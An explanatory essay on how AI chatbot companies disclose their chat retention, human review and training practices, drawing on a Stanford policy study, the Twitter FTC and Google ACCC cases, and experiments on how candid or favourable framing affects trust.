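OpenAI is not unusual. King and colleagues at Stanford University studied the consumer chatbots of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to collect any documents the chatbot showed new users, which gave them 28 documents in total. They labelled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, with some from the GDPR, and a second team member checked each person's work. They did not use language models for this because of the risk of errors.

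The researchers concluded that all six companies train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic joined the others during the study, when it announced in August 2025 that it would switch from opt-in to opt-out. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its written policies did not mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot. The companies typically excluded business customers' data unless those customers opted in.

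On retention, the ordinary rules varied widely:

- Google kept chats for 18 months by default, and users could choose three months or 36.
- Anthropic kept them for 30 days if the user had opted out of training, and for five years otherwise.
- Meta kept information "as long as we need it" to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests.

Exceptions often let companies keep chats longer than their ordinary rules did. Google kept human-reviewed chats for three years, detached from the user's account, so a user who chose three months could still have some chats on file for twelve times as long. King and colleagues wrote that every company appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but their comparison table listed only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. Perhaps the table shows the ordinary rule and the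 text includes the exceptions. If so, the broader claim may go too far for Anthropic, which, according to The Batch, keeps flagged content for up to two years. Even careful researchers could not settle the point, which suggests that the companies' documents are unclear.

The policies did not explain how the companies stored chats or when, if ever, they separated the chats from users' identities. Only Google's and OpenAI's policies discussed people reading chats to train models, and both warned users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Only Microsoft's described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

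Companies disclosed other facts, but in places where few people would look. King and colleagues found that nearly every company described practices in a linked page or FAQ that its main privacy policy did not mention. For OpenAI alone, they had to read six documents. They add that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the linked pages.

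The study covers what companies wrote at one moment, not what they did, and several policies changed while it was under way. It is better evidence of poor disclosure than of bad practice, since a company might well delete chats promptly without saying so.

### "May", "might" and "as necessary"

Companies often use vague wording instead of giving facts. "We may review your conversations" can mean that the company has the right to review them but never does, that it reviews one chat in a million, or that it reviews thousands every day. King and colleagues cautiously assumed that a practice was happening unless the company explicitly ruled it out.

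*A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) tests how people respond to such wording. The researchers collected the vague terms in 15 privacy policies and sorted them into four kinds: conditions such as "as necessary", generalisations such as "typically", words of possibility such as "may", and loose quantities such as "some". They then showed people pairs of statements and asked which was vaguer. They ranked the wordings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each wording *i* a score *v*ᵢ and sets the probability that people find it vaguer than wording *j* at *v*ᵢ / (*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ). People would judge a wording with three times another's score to be the vaguer one 75 per cent of the time. The researchers also used the model to estimate how combining vague terms in a single sentence affects its vagueness.

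In surveys using short scenarios with varied wording, people became less willing to share personal information as the statements became vaguer. This is a problem for companies that use "may" to sound reassuring. However, the participants had been asked to read the statements, which most users never do. In practice, vague wording probably harms a company little when it publishes the policy and more when a journalist explains what the words covered.

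Data breach notices show the same habit. *You "Might" Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 notices that companies had sent to consumers. The notices were long and required advanced reading skills, and many played down or obscured the likelihood that the recipient was affected. The study did not measure how recipients reacted, but someone who reads "your data may have been involved" has little idea whether to freeze their credit.

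Sometimes a company has to say "may" to be honest. A company that has been breached may not yet know whose data the attacker took, and one whose reviewers decide each case on its facts can't promise to refer every case to the police. The company should then say what the outcome depends on and roughly how often it happens. Users learn less from "we may contact the police" than from "we contact the police if two reviewers agree that someone is in immediate danger, which happened 85 times last year".

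### One sentence rewritten

The Amazon notice that King and colleagues relied on told users that their interactions "may be reviewed and retained" so that the company could provide, develop and improve its services, including AI models. It named no reviewer, no trigger and no period. A company that reviews chats for safety might replace a sentence like that with this one, if the details were true of it:

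> Software checks every message you send and every reply you get. If it flags a conversation as a possible plan to hurt someone, one of our employees reads that conversation and your other chats from the past 30 days. We delete flagged conversations after one year and all others after 30 days. If two reviewers agree that someone is in immediate danger, we send the police the conversation, including the model's replies, along with your name and contact details. Last year we read about one conversation in 10,000 and contacted the police 85 times.

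The rewrite is five sentences instead of one, and each of them binds the company. It can't hire contractors to read chats, or let staff read them at random to check quality, without first changing the notice. It has to build a system that deletes flagged chats after a year, including the copies in backups and reviewers' case files. When it refers a chat to the police, it has to send the whole exchange. It also has to count its reviews and referrals and update the figures each year, even if they rise sharply.

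Those commitments carry legal weight. If a contractor reads the chats, the company has made a false express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material. Vague wording appeals to lawyers largely because it is harder to violate. But it doesn't remove the legal risk, because a company that says it "may" read chats when it reads thousands a day could still mislead a reasonable reader.

The precise version doesn't explain which phrases set off the software, because that would help people planning violence avoid them. It also doesn't promise to tell users that someone has read their chats, because a warning could endanger a victim. If the company does tell them in ordinary cases, such as when a reviewer finds that a flag was a mistake, it should say so, since many users would care more about that than about how long the company keeps the file.

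## Giving the reason when safety is not the only one

A company can describe a change accurately and still mislead people about why it made the change. The risk is greatest when the safety reason is true. For example, keeping chats for longer helps a company catch attackers, but it also lets the company learn what customers want and where its product fails. If it mentions only the attackers, readers will reasonably conclude that it keeps their chats only to catch attackers.

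Two cases from 2022 help show how fully a company must explain its reasons. In the United States, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after it asked users for contact details for security but also used them for advertising. In Australia, Google won a case over a pop-up that described wider use of people's data as "new features".

### Twitter's security prompts

From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses from users to protect their accounts. It asked for them in three situations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), which the department filed on the FTC's behalf:

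- About two million people gave a phone number to turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a texted code as well as a password.
- About 37 million gave a number or email address so that they could get back into their accounts if they lost their passwords.
- About 104 million responded to a prompt that Twitter showed when it detected suspicious activity or suspected that a banned user had returned. They had to answer to regain full access.

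Twitter used these details for security, but from January 2014 it also let advertisers upload lists of email addresses, and later phone numbers. It matched these lists against the details it held so that advertisers could target those people on Twitter. Advertising brought in $2.99 billion of the company's $3.4 billion revenue in 2019. Twitter did not mention the advertising use in the prompts, on the screens that followed or on the help pages they linked to.

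Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, said in the FTC's announcement that Twitter had obtained the data "on the pretext" of security. But the government alleged only that Twitter had told people about one use and left out another that would have mattered to them, not that it had invented the security purpose. A company therefore can't defend itself by proving that its safety reason was sincere.

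There was little evidence that the second use mattered. The department pointed to the hostile public reaction after Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019, and the FTC doubted that 140 million people would have handed over their details if they had known. Many of the people locked out of their accounts would probably have given them anyway, but knowing could still have changed which details they gave, since they could have used a spare email address.

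The FTC advised other businesses, "What the text giveth, a privacy policy or buried disclaimer cannot taketh away." It explained that people may rely on what a company tells them when it asks for their information, and that a contradictory statement elsewhere on the website is unlikely to correct a false impression. An AI company that writes "for safety" in a pop-up and "to improve our services" in its privacy policy would have the same problem.

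Twitter settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022), it had to:

- pay $150 million, or about a dollar for each user affected;
- stop using the details it had collected for security to serve ads;
- tell users what it had done;
- offer a secure way to log in that didn't require a phone number;
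- run a privacy and security programme, with outside assessments for 20 years.

The government could demand the money because Twitter was already under a 2011 FTC order not to misrepresent how it protected users' information. A company without such an order would not face that penalty, though the FTC could still seek the other restrictions.

The advertising ban covered only details that people had given to enable a security feature. Twitter could still use the same phone number for ads if the user provided it separately and Twitter was honest about the purpose. The restriction therefore followed from the reason Twitter had given for collecting the details, since using a phone number for advertising is not inherently wrong.

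X, formerly Twitter, asked the FTC on 15 May 2026 to set aside or modify the order, according to *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* (Budington, 2026). The company argued that the terms were "imposed on a company that no longer exists" (MediaPost, *Musk To FTC*, 2026). Three senators urged the FTC in July to refuse. The petition concerns whether the order should keep binding X, so granting it would not necessarily mean that the FTC now approves of the prompts.

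Facebook had faced a similar charge three years earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) alleged that the company had used phone numbers for advertising after users provided them for two-factor authentication. World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order* places the practice between November 2015 and March 2018. The charge was one count in a larger privacy case that Facebook settled for $5 billion.

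### Google's "new features"

On 28 June 2016, Google began asking account holders to agree to a change in how it used their data. Until then, it had used their account data to target ads only on its own services, such as Search and YouTube. If they agreed, Google could link their activity on other companies' websites and apps to their accounts, then use the combined record to target ads across the web on all their devices. According to its internal documents, Google expected this to raise its advertising revenue significantly.

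Google headed the pop-up "Some new features for your Google Account" and described the features as optional, "giving you more control over the data Google collects and how it's used". In the first of two numbered points, Google said more information would be available in the account, making it easier to review and control. It then added that this could include browsing data from Chrome and activity on websites and apps that partner with Google. In the second, it said it would use the information to "make ads across the web more relevant for you". Users could click "I AGREE" or "MORE OPTIONS".

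The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Google in 2020, arguing that the pop-up was a half-truth. An earlier Australian judgment had said that a half-truth "may be worse than a blatant lie" because people who hear one think they have been told everything. The ACCC contended that users would take "more information will be available" to mean that they could now see data Google already held about them, when Google was going to link new data to their accounts. Google had described the change only as a benefit to users and had not mentioned that its privacy policy was changing too. The ACCC's chair, Rod Sims, said that people effectively pay for Google's services with their data, so Google had raised the "price" without their knowledge.

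The ACCC also had Google's own records. In tests in 2015 and 2016, most participants did not understand that Google would combine their data, and most did not read the text closely. One document listed the aim as "Maximise conversion". Google removed the word "privacy" from later drafts, and the ACCC suggested this was because testers were less likely to agree when they saw it.

In December 2022, Justice Yates of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the case, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2022). He found that Google had told users about everything the ACCC accused it of leaving out. Google had not used the word "combine", but he thought a reasonable person would have understood that the new data would be added to the old data in their account and that Google could use all of it. He also found that Google did not have to mention privacy, because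 anyone who agreed to the changes as described must have been content with their effect on privacy.

He drew a different conclusion from the internal documents. He wrote that it was hardly surprising Google wanted people to agree, and that the documents also listed informed consent as an aim. Google had kept revising the text in response to its tests.

### Page 1 and the people who skip it

The judge treated the first page of the pop-up as critical. If Google had misled people there, it could not have relied on the chance that some would click through to other pages and learn the truth. This is close to the FTC's view of buried disclaimers.

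On a phone, however, "Page 1" filled four screens, and the facts about other websites and apps appeared only after scrolling. The judge counted all four screens as a single source of information. *Federal Court dismisses the ACCC's allegations*, an article by Downes, Guyot and other lawyers at the firm Allens, describes the "first screen" as critical. That standard is stricter than the ruling, but it is a better guide for drafting a notice because many people will never scroll.

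The lawyers also see a possible conflict with guidance from Australia's privacy regulator, which suggests that companies can publish a short version of a privacy policy with links to the detail. The two seem compatible as long as the short version includes the unwelcome fact. Google's pop-up linked to further detail, and the judge saw nothing wrong with that.

Google's staff had sorted account holders into "Skippers, Skimmers and Readers" and tried to write for all of them. The judge considered only those who had at least read page 1, because the ACCC complained of missing information, and adding it would not have helped someone who read nothing. He added that people who did not take the trouble to read the page were not acting reasonably in their own interests.

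This is a reasonable way to decide whether Google broke the law, but it is a poor standard for writing an honest notice. A company that knows from its own tests that most people skim can put the main facts where skimmers will see them. Google could have used the heading "Let us use your activity on other sites to choose your ads", which is much clearer than the one it chose and five words longer.

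Justice Yates had little evidence of what users understood. The ACCC called no consumers as witnesses, and each side hired an economist. The ACCC's economist used behavioural science to predict that people would click "I AGREE" without understanding it, while Google's economist used other findings from the same field to predict that they would be more cautious. Justice Yates was unwilling to decide the case on untested predictions. A survey showing that people had misread the final version might have helped the ACCC a good deal.

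### The rule the cases support

The cases suggest that a company may describe a change favourably if it states the unwelcome fact plainly in the same place, but it may not leave out a second purpose that would matter to people. Google called its change a set of features but also told people it would use their activity on other sites to target ads. Twitter didn't mention ads. If it had written "Add a phone number to protect your account. We will also use it to show you ads", the government would have had a much weaker case.

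Australian law also covers omissions. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)* (2021), an unrelated case with the same title, another judge found that Google had misled some Android users about a setting called Location History. They could reasonably believe that Google would not keep their location data while Location History was off, but a second setting, Web & App Activity, still let Google keep it.

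This contrast makes the rule look more certain than it is. Twitter settled, so no court ruled on whether its prompts were deceptive, and the 2011 order against Twitter gave the government extra leverage. The Google case did end in a judgment, but it came from one judge ruling on one pop-up under Australian consumer law. An American court that applied the FTC's rule on misleading headlines could see the same pop-up differently.

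The Google ruling also leaves open whether a company must admit that it benefits. The ACCC raised this in argument but had not included it in its formal claim, so the judge set it aside as irrelevant. He did remark that the changes had real benefits for users, who could judge for themselves whether those were worth it. Neither case establishes a duty to disclose a motive as distinct from a use of the data. If a company keeps chats partly to defend itself in court, its lawyers will use them, and it should disclose that use. If it tightens its rules partly to get better press, the law gives much less guidance. But a company that writes "our only reason is safety" is making a factual claim about its motives, which investigators can check against its emails.

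### Drafting a notice with two purposes

Suppose a chatbot company plans to keep chats for 180 days instead of 30. Its safety team wants to catch people who spread an attack over months, and its product team wants to study how people use the chatbot for long projects. The marketing department drafts this:

> **Keeping our community safe.** To protect you from misuse, we are extending how long we store conversations from 30 to 180 days. This will also help us give you a better experience.

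The draft states both the new period and the old one, which many companies don't do. But "a better experience" could refer to the safety benefits, and readers wouldn't guess from it that product staff will read chats. The company can fix this in four steps.

The company should list every use of the stored chats by asking each team that can open them what it does with them, because the lawyers who write notices may not know. The order that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California entered against Twitter contains a useful checklist. Before starting a practice that poses a material privacy risk, Twitter must record what it will collect, how it will use the data and for how long, who outside the company will receive it, and why it considers its notice sufficient. It must also record where it asks for the data, for example under security settings or in response to a prompt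 reading "Get Better Ads!", which matters because people expect different things in each setting.

In the invented company, the safety team scans chats for patterns, reads those that its software flags, and trains the software on them. The product team reads a sample to find bad answers and test new versions. The company learns that the sales team has also been counting popular topics to decide which features to charge extra for. Nobody had thought to mention this, and the company decides to stop the counting.

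The company should then ask how long each team would need the data if no other team used it. If the product team could manage with 30 days, the company could cut off that team's access after that, and safety would then be the only reason for the longer period. If the safety team needed only 60 days and the product team wanted 180, it would be false to give safety as the reason for the last 120. In this case, both teams want the full period, so the company must give both reasons.

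A company should tell users how it benefits from a change. "To give you a better experience" describes the product team's work as a favour to the user. It would be more candid to write that better answers help the company keep customers, and the company should be truthful about this even if it loses some goodwill.

People who learn that a company will keep their chats six times longer are likely to wonder whether it will use them for advertising, sell them or train on them. Twitter had to promise in its notice to users that it would not use phone numbers given for login security for advertising without consent. Such promises can also mislead. "We never sell your data" is reassuring, but it may distract readers from the fact that staff read the data. A company should therefore rule out the uses that the change makes people worry about, and state alongside that promise how it does use the data.

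**Check that each statement would survive an internal audit.** The Twitter order is a good model here as well. Twitter has to keep the materials behind its public statements on privacy, copies of each notice, and any records that call its compliance into question. Its outside assessors may not rely mainly on the word of management. The invented company can apply the same standard before it publishes anything:

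| Draft statement | What the auditor checks | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| "We need 180 days to catch slow attacks" | Past attacks, and how far back staff had to look | Eleven attacks that a 30-day record would have missed, the longest lasting five months. The statement stands. |
| "The product team's sample is anonymous" | The files the team actually receives | Account names are gone, but users' own names and addresses remain in what they typed. The statement is false. |
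| "We never train on these chats" | Training records for every model, including classifiers | Flagged chats train the misuse detector. The statement is false. |
| "We delete chats after 180 days" | Deletion logs and every team's copies | The product team's copies have no deletion date. The company must set one before it sends the notice. |

Three of the four statements are inaccurate, although the people who wrote them probably believed them. "We never train on these chats" was true only of the main model, which is the one most people would have in mind. The safety team's records support the first statement, which justifies the whole change. Without those records, the company would have been guessing at how long it needed.

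After the corrections, the notice might read:

> **We will keep new chats for longer, for safety and to improve our product.** From 1 March we will keep them for 180 days instead of 30. Our safety team needs the longer record to catch people who spread an attack over several months. The team reads chats that our software flags as possible misuse, and we use those chats to train that software. Our product team will also read a sample of chats to find bad answers and test new versions of the chatbot, which helps us keep customers. We remove your account name from the sample, but not personal details you typed. We do not use your chats for advertising, sell them, or use them to train the model that answers you. We will still delete chats from before 1 March after 30 days.

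Both purposes are in the heading, so even people who skim will see them. The company's lawyers may object that mentioning the product team invites complaints about a change that the safety team could justify alone. If so, the company can keep the product team out of the older chats and drop the product reason, or let users refuse the product use while the safety rule applies to everyone. Anthropic gave both safety and product reasons for its 2025 switch to opt-out training.

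## What favourable framing does to trust

A company with both a public-spirited and a self-interested reason for a change may be tempted to give only the first. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied this kind of choice for more than twenty years. They have found that companies lose trust when people catch them hiding their self-interest, but that admitting it can also reduce trust. This only partly supports the common argument that companies benefit from candour because readers will guess the self-interested reason anyway and trust them less for hiding it. Self-interest alone may therefore not be enough to make a company write an honest notice.

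### Companies that support good causes

The best-known test comes from two marketing professors, Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier. According to Coppock's *Coming Clean* (2003), they gave 160 students short descriptions of unnamed companies that supported good causes, such as a software company that paid its employees to tutor people in computer skills. Some students read only that the company hoped to help solve a social problem, while others also read that it hoped to sell more software. The researchers also varied how obvious the company's benefit was. They then asked the students why they thought the company had started the programme, and had them rate its trustworthiness, sincerity and other qualities on a seven-point scale.

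Students gave the lowest ratings to companies that obviously stood to gain but claimed only to be serving the public. Companies that admitted an obvious interest were not rated lower for it. Forehand and Grier concluded that people accept a company benefiting from its good works but object if it seems to be hiding the benefit.

The result reversed among students who had not spotted the company's interest for themselves, with lower ratings going to the companies that admitted it. According to van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester (2020), in *Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry*, candour helped only when earlier questions had prompted people to think about the company's motives before rating it.

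Nobody prompts the reader of a pop-up in this way. A security officer or a journalist will look for the company's motive without being prompted, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes probably won't. Grier advised companies to find out how sceptical their customers are, and Coppock concluded that candour matters more as scepticism grows. This is sensible marketing advice but a poor rule for notices, because readers who haven't recognised the company's interest most need to be told about it.

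### The oil company experiments

*Sustainability or Profitability?* (de Vries, Terwel and colleagues, 2015) seemed to be the strongest evidence that candour helps. In three experiments, Dutch participants read about an imaginary oil company investing in carbon capture and storage, which means trapping carbon dioxide and keeping it out of the air. Some read that the company was doing this for the environment, and others that it was doing it for profit. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they suspected the company of greenwashing, or pretending to be greener than it was.

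In all three experiments, people were more suspicious of the company that cited the environment. In the first, they were also more suspicious of a company that gave no reason than of one that cited profit. But only 157 people remained across the three experiments after the researchers excluded those who failed control questions. With so few people, researchers can reliably detect only very large effects and are more likely to find effects that don't exist.

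Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated the second experiment in Norway. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not adjust them to suit the results. The table compares the four experiments, and its last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

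| Experiment | People | Suspicion, environmental reason | Suspicion, profit reason | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues, first | 57, in three groups | 5.50 | 3.56 | 1.26 |
| Second | 46 | 4.96 | 3.65 | 0.98 |
| Third | 54 | 5.17 | 3.43 | 1.43 |
| Løhre and colleagues | About 175 | 4.30 | 4.41 | −0.09 |

The Norwegian study did not reproduce the effect. It had 516 participants, but only about 175 were in the two groups that directly repeated the Dutch experiment, because the study also tested a construction company and a third, mixed reason. Those two groups still gave it a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. The margin of error ran from −0.38 to 0.21, so a small effect in the original direction remains possible.

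The result for mixed reasons is the most useful part of the study for anyone writing a notice. Companies that cited both the environment and profit aroused about as much suspicion as companies that cited only one of them. Løhre and colleagues also asked people to rate how much they liked the company on a seven-point scale. People who read only the profit reason rated it 0.53 points lower than those who read only the environmental reason, and 0.40 points lower than those who read both. The 0.13-point gap between the environmental and mixed reasons was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that adding a selfish reason to a good one does a company little harm, though not that it helps.

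Løhre and colleagues offer several explanations for the failed replication. The Dutch researchers collected their data in 2010, during a public dispute over a planned carbon storage site in Barendrecht, which may have made participants unusually alert to motives. Norwegians may also think better of oil companies because their economy depends heavily on oil. The first explanation would fit Forehand and Grier's finding that candour helps most with people who are already suspicious. But such explanations are easy to find afterwards, and the original result may have been a fluke of small samples. The larger, preregistered study deserves more weight.

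### When admitting a benefit costs trust

Other researchers have found that candour hurts. Van Prooijen and her colleagues showed 117 people in the Netherlands a web page from a fictional oil company that was cutting its emissions. Everyone read that the company was concerned about the environment. Some also read that the cuts would save it money, some that the law was becoming stricter, and some both.

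People who read about the savings rated the company's concern as less sincere than people who did not (3.53 against 3.89 on a seven-point scale). They were also more inclined to think the company was exploiting environmental problems for its own success (4.63 against 4.08). Mentioning the law also made the company seem less sincere, but not more selfish. The sample was small and recruited through social media.

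If the same is true of monitoring, a company would lose the least trust by giving the law as its reason. This could tempt a company to cite the law for practices the law doesn't require. The duty to report child sexual abuse material, for example, doesn't explain why a company would keep everyone's chats for 180 days. A notice that cites a legal duty should name the duty and the data it covers.

Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, found a stronger version of the penalty. In one experiment, people read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. They judged him less moral if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, although he did more good at the shelter. People who read both stories rated his morality about equally in each.

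Another experiment used a real campaign in which Gap had pledged half the profits from certain products to fighting HIV/AIDS and malaria. Of 206 participants, some read about the pledge, and others read the same text plus a sentence saying that Gap kept the other half. That sentence reduced Gap's average score for being liked and trusted from 5.91 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. People who had read nothing about the campaign scored Gap at 5.74. When the researchers also reminded people that Gap did not have to donate anything, the score was 5.83.

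*The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated two of Newman and Cain's experiments with 501 people and confirmed the results. It did not repeat the Gap experiment, which is the one most like a company's notice to users.

The researchers, not Gap, pointed out the profit, so these results may not mean that a company should keep quiet about its product team. In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) ran six experiments with 4,732 participants to test what happens when people admit their own gain. He first repeated the story of the homeless shelter and added a version in which the man tells the woman at his interview that he is only there because he wants to date her. Participants who read that version rated him as highly at the shelter as at the coffee shop.

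A later experiment is closer to business. The owner of a small drug company asks investors for loans. She expects a profit of $7 million and also plans to give the drug free to poor people. Participants knew all this, and rated how moral she was on a nine-point scale:

- If she told investors about the free drug but not the profit, they gave her 6.32.
- If she had no plan to give the drug away and told investors about the profit, they gave her 7.45.
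- If she told investors about both, they gave her 7.99.

Hafenbrädl argues that people reserve praise and trust for good deeds that involve a sacrifice. On this account, someone who accepts the praise without making the sacrifice looks like a cheat, but admitting the benefit avoids this because the person is no longer asking for praise. In another experiment, people thought worse of a resort owner who advertised that he had cleaned up a beach than of one who did the same work without advertising it.

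The safest notice may be one in which the company claims no credit. It could write "We are keeping chats for longer to catch attackers and improve our product", which only explains what it is doing, rather than ask for praise with "Because your safety is our priority, we are keeping chats for longer".

### Notices that lower trust by themselves

Even a complete disclosure can reduce trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less after a similar admission. Gentler wording, such as adding that a human had checked the work, did not prevent the drop. But trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI.

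These experiments were about people who use AI in their work. *The Bulletproof Glass Effect* (Brough, Norton and colleagues, 2022) examines formal privacy notices, which are closer to monitoring notices. Most of the managers surveyed expected privacy notices to make customers feel more secure. In a field study and five online experiments, formal notices instead reduced trust and interest in buying, even when they emphasised protection. The paper compares this to bulletproof glass, which can make customers feel more vulnerable although it protects them. Conspicuously leaving out privacy information also put people off.

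The effect did not occur when people already had a reason to distrust the company, or when the notice contained a sign of goodwill. The phrase "We care about your privacy" was enough of a sign, according to WPTV's *Push for tighter cybersecurity has side effects for workers, shoppers*. Aaron Brough told the station that such phrases build trust but give consumers no legal protection.

This is evidence that favourable framing works, at least on first reading. A company can still use friendly language, but it should include a specific commitment. "We care about your privacy, so only six trained reviewers can open a flagged chat" is as warm as "We care about your privacy" alone, and it makes a commitment that an auditor could check.

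### When people find out

Researchers call revealing your own bad news before somebody else does "stealing thunder." In the three experiments in *Softening the blow* (2014), this did less damage than a third party revealing the same information if the company already had a poor reputation, but made no difference if its reputation was good. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. A company that opens its notice by praising its own transparency may therefore lose some of the benefit.

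The experiments on stated motives mostly measure first impressions, before anyone checks the company's account. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) measured trust before and after the truth came out. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, which describes much favourable framing well.

In one experiment, 80 students each tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer the researchers had trained. The land was worth much more for commercial use than for housing, and the buyer secretly planned to use it commercially. When the students asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered, misleading the students with true statements such as that the firm had only ever developed housing before.

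Students who heard the truth were willing to accept $53.6 million on average, against $46.5 million for those who heard the misleading truth and $45.2 million for those who heard the lie. At that point, the students trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. They then learned the buyers' plans and rated the buyers' honesty on a seven-point scale. The truthful buyers got 5.99, the palterers (those who told the misleading truth) 2.98 and the liars 2.32, with no statistically reliable difference between the last two. In an online version, 155 people rated their trust in a truthful buyer at 3.54, against 2.54 for a palterer and 2.18 for a liar.

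Harvard has since accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, of misconduct involving data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, her co-authors record who collected this paper's data. Three of them state that Gino collected data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth did not know. The property experiments therefore appear sound, as far as her co-authors can tell.

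People who discover the truth give a company little credit for literal accuracy. Suppose a company writes that longer retention will "give you a better experience", and users later learn that product staff read their chats. The company can prove that the sentence was true, but users will probably treat it much like a lie.

People are more forgiving of mistakes than of deliberate acts. In a student thesis, van Nieuwpoort found that an intentional crisis damaged a company's reputation more than an accidental one, and that the company's reputation suffered less if it disclosed the crisis itself. A thesis is weak evidence, but the difference is plausible, and it matters because a notice can omit the same fact by accident or on purpose. A company may not mention that its sales team has access because nobody asked the sales team, or because somebody decided that mentioning it would upset people.

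If the company left a fact out of the notice by mistake, it can correct the notice, explain how it discovered the omission, and show how it will catch the next one. If it left the fact out on purpose, it has to admit that. Calling the choice an oversight would be another deception, which a single internal email could expose.

### From carbon capture to chat logs

Most of these experiments concern good works, such as an oil company capturing carbon, that ask nothing of the people reading about them. Keeping people's chats for longer takes something from them, which gives them a reason to wonder why. Van Prooijen and her colleagues suspect that admitting a profit motive helps when an initiative arouses suspicion, as carbon capture can, but not when people already like it, as they tend to like wind power. Longer retention is more like carbon capture, so admitting a second reason may be better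 received in a monitoring notice than in most of the experiments.

Users can also learn more from a company's reason for monitoring than from its reason for good works. The oil company captures the same carbon whether it wants profit or a better climate, but if an AI company keeps chats for product reasons, its product staff will probably read some of them. Users who discover that reason later also learn who may have seen their words, so the discovery could be more damaging than it would be for the oil company.

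However, participants in these studies usually read a few paragraphs about a stranger and answered straight away. A chatbot's users may have relied on it for years, and may not be bothered by a revelation that survey participants would judge harshly. They may also say they trust the company less but keep using the chatbot. Business customers differ from both groups because they have contracts and staff whose job is to read notices.

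None of the experiments above tested a notice about AI monitoring, but such an experiment would not be hard to design. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compares news readers who see no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. A researcher could show chatbot users a data retention notice that mentions only safety, one that adds a line about the product reason, or one that also explains who reads what. Half of each group would then read a news story revealing all the ways the company uses the data. The researcher would measure both how much people said they trusted the company and what they were willing to tell the chatbot. The company should be fictional, because sending the misleading notice to real customers would deceive them.

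### When framing pays

Suppose a company that uses favourable framing gains *g* if nobody exposes the framing and loses *L* if somebody does, both compared with an honest notice. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. The company therefore benefits on average only if *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is telling its business customers about longer retention. A flattering notice would keep two customers who would leave after an honest one. If a newspaper later revealed what the notice left out, the company would lose 18 customers who would have stayed after an honest one. So *g* is 2, *L* is 18, and the break-even chance of exposure is 2/20, or 10 per cent. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the flattering notice gains the company one customer on average. If it is 20 per cent, the company loses two on average.

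Nobody has measured *g* and *L* for a monitoring notice, but the experiments give a very rough estimate of each. Løhre and colleagues found that people liked a company 0.13 points more when it left out its profit motive. In the online experiment by Rogers and colleagues, people trusted an exposed palterer 1.00 point less than an honest buyer. Both scales had seven points, though they measured different things. Together, the two figures give a break-even chance of about 12 per cent, or zero if the 0.13 gain was only noise.

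Hafenbrädl's last experiment suggests the opposite. In a game with real money, 1,522 people each had 30 cents and could send any part of it to a partner. The researcher tripled whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to give back, so sending more showed more trust. Before the game, the partners had a chance to give a bonus payment to charity. Some refused, then donated after they were offered a larger bonus for themselves.

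Players first decided how much to send a partner they knew nothing about, then learned what the partner had done and could change the amount. They cut it by 5.61 cents on average when the partner had donated only for the larger bonus but announced just the donation, and by 2.55 cents when the partner admitted the bonus. They raised it by 0.93 cents when the partner had donated straight away.

A partner who hid the bonus successfully would have looked like one who had donated straight away. Compared with admitting it, hiding it would therefore gain 3.48 cents if it worked and lose 3.06 cents if it failed. On these figures, hiding a motive would pay as long as the chance of being found out was below about 53 per cent. Hafenbrädl did not make this calculation, and his partners were admitting to a purely selfish motive, which costs more than admitting a mixed one. They were also strangers with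 no customers to lose.

A company therefore can't count on the sum to favour honesty, and the answer depends heavily on the chance of exposure.

### What makes exposure more likely

The risk accumulates when a company publishes many notices. If it frames ten of them favourably, and the exposure of any one would make customers reread and resent all ten, then with the invented numbers above the chance of any exposure must stay below 10 per cent. Each notice can therefore carry a risk of only about 1 per cent.

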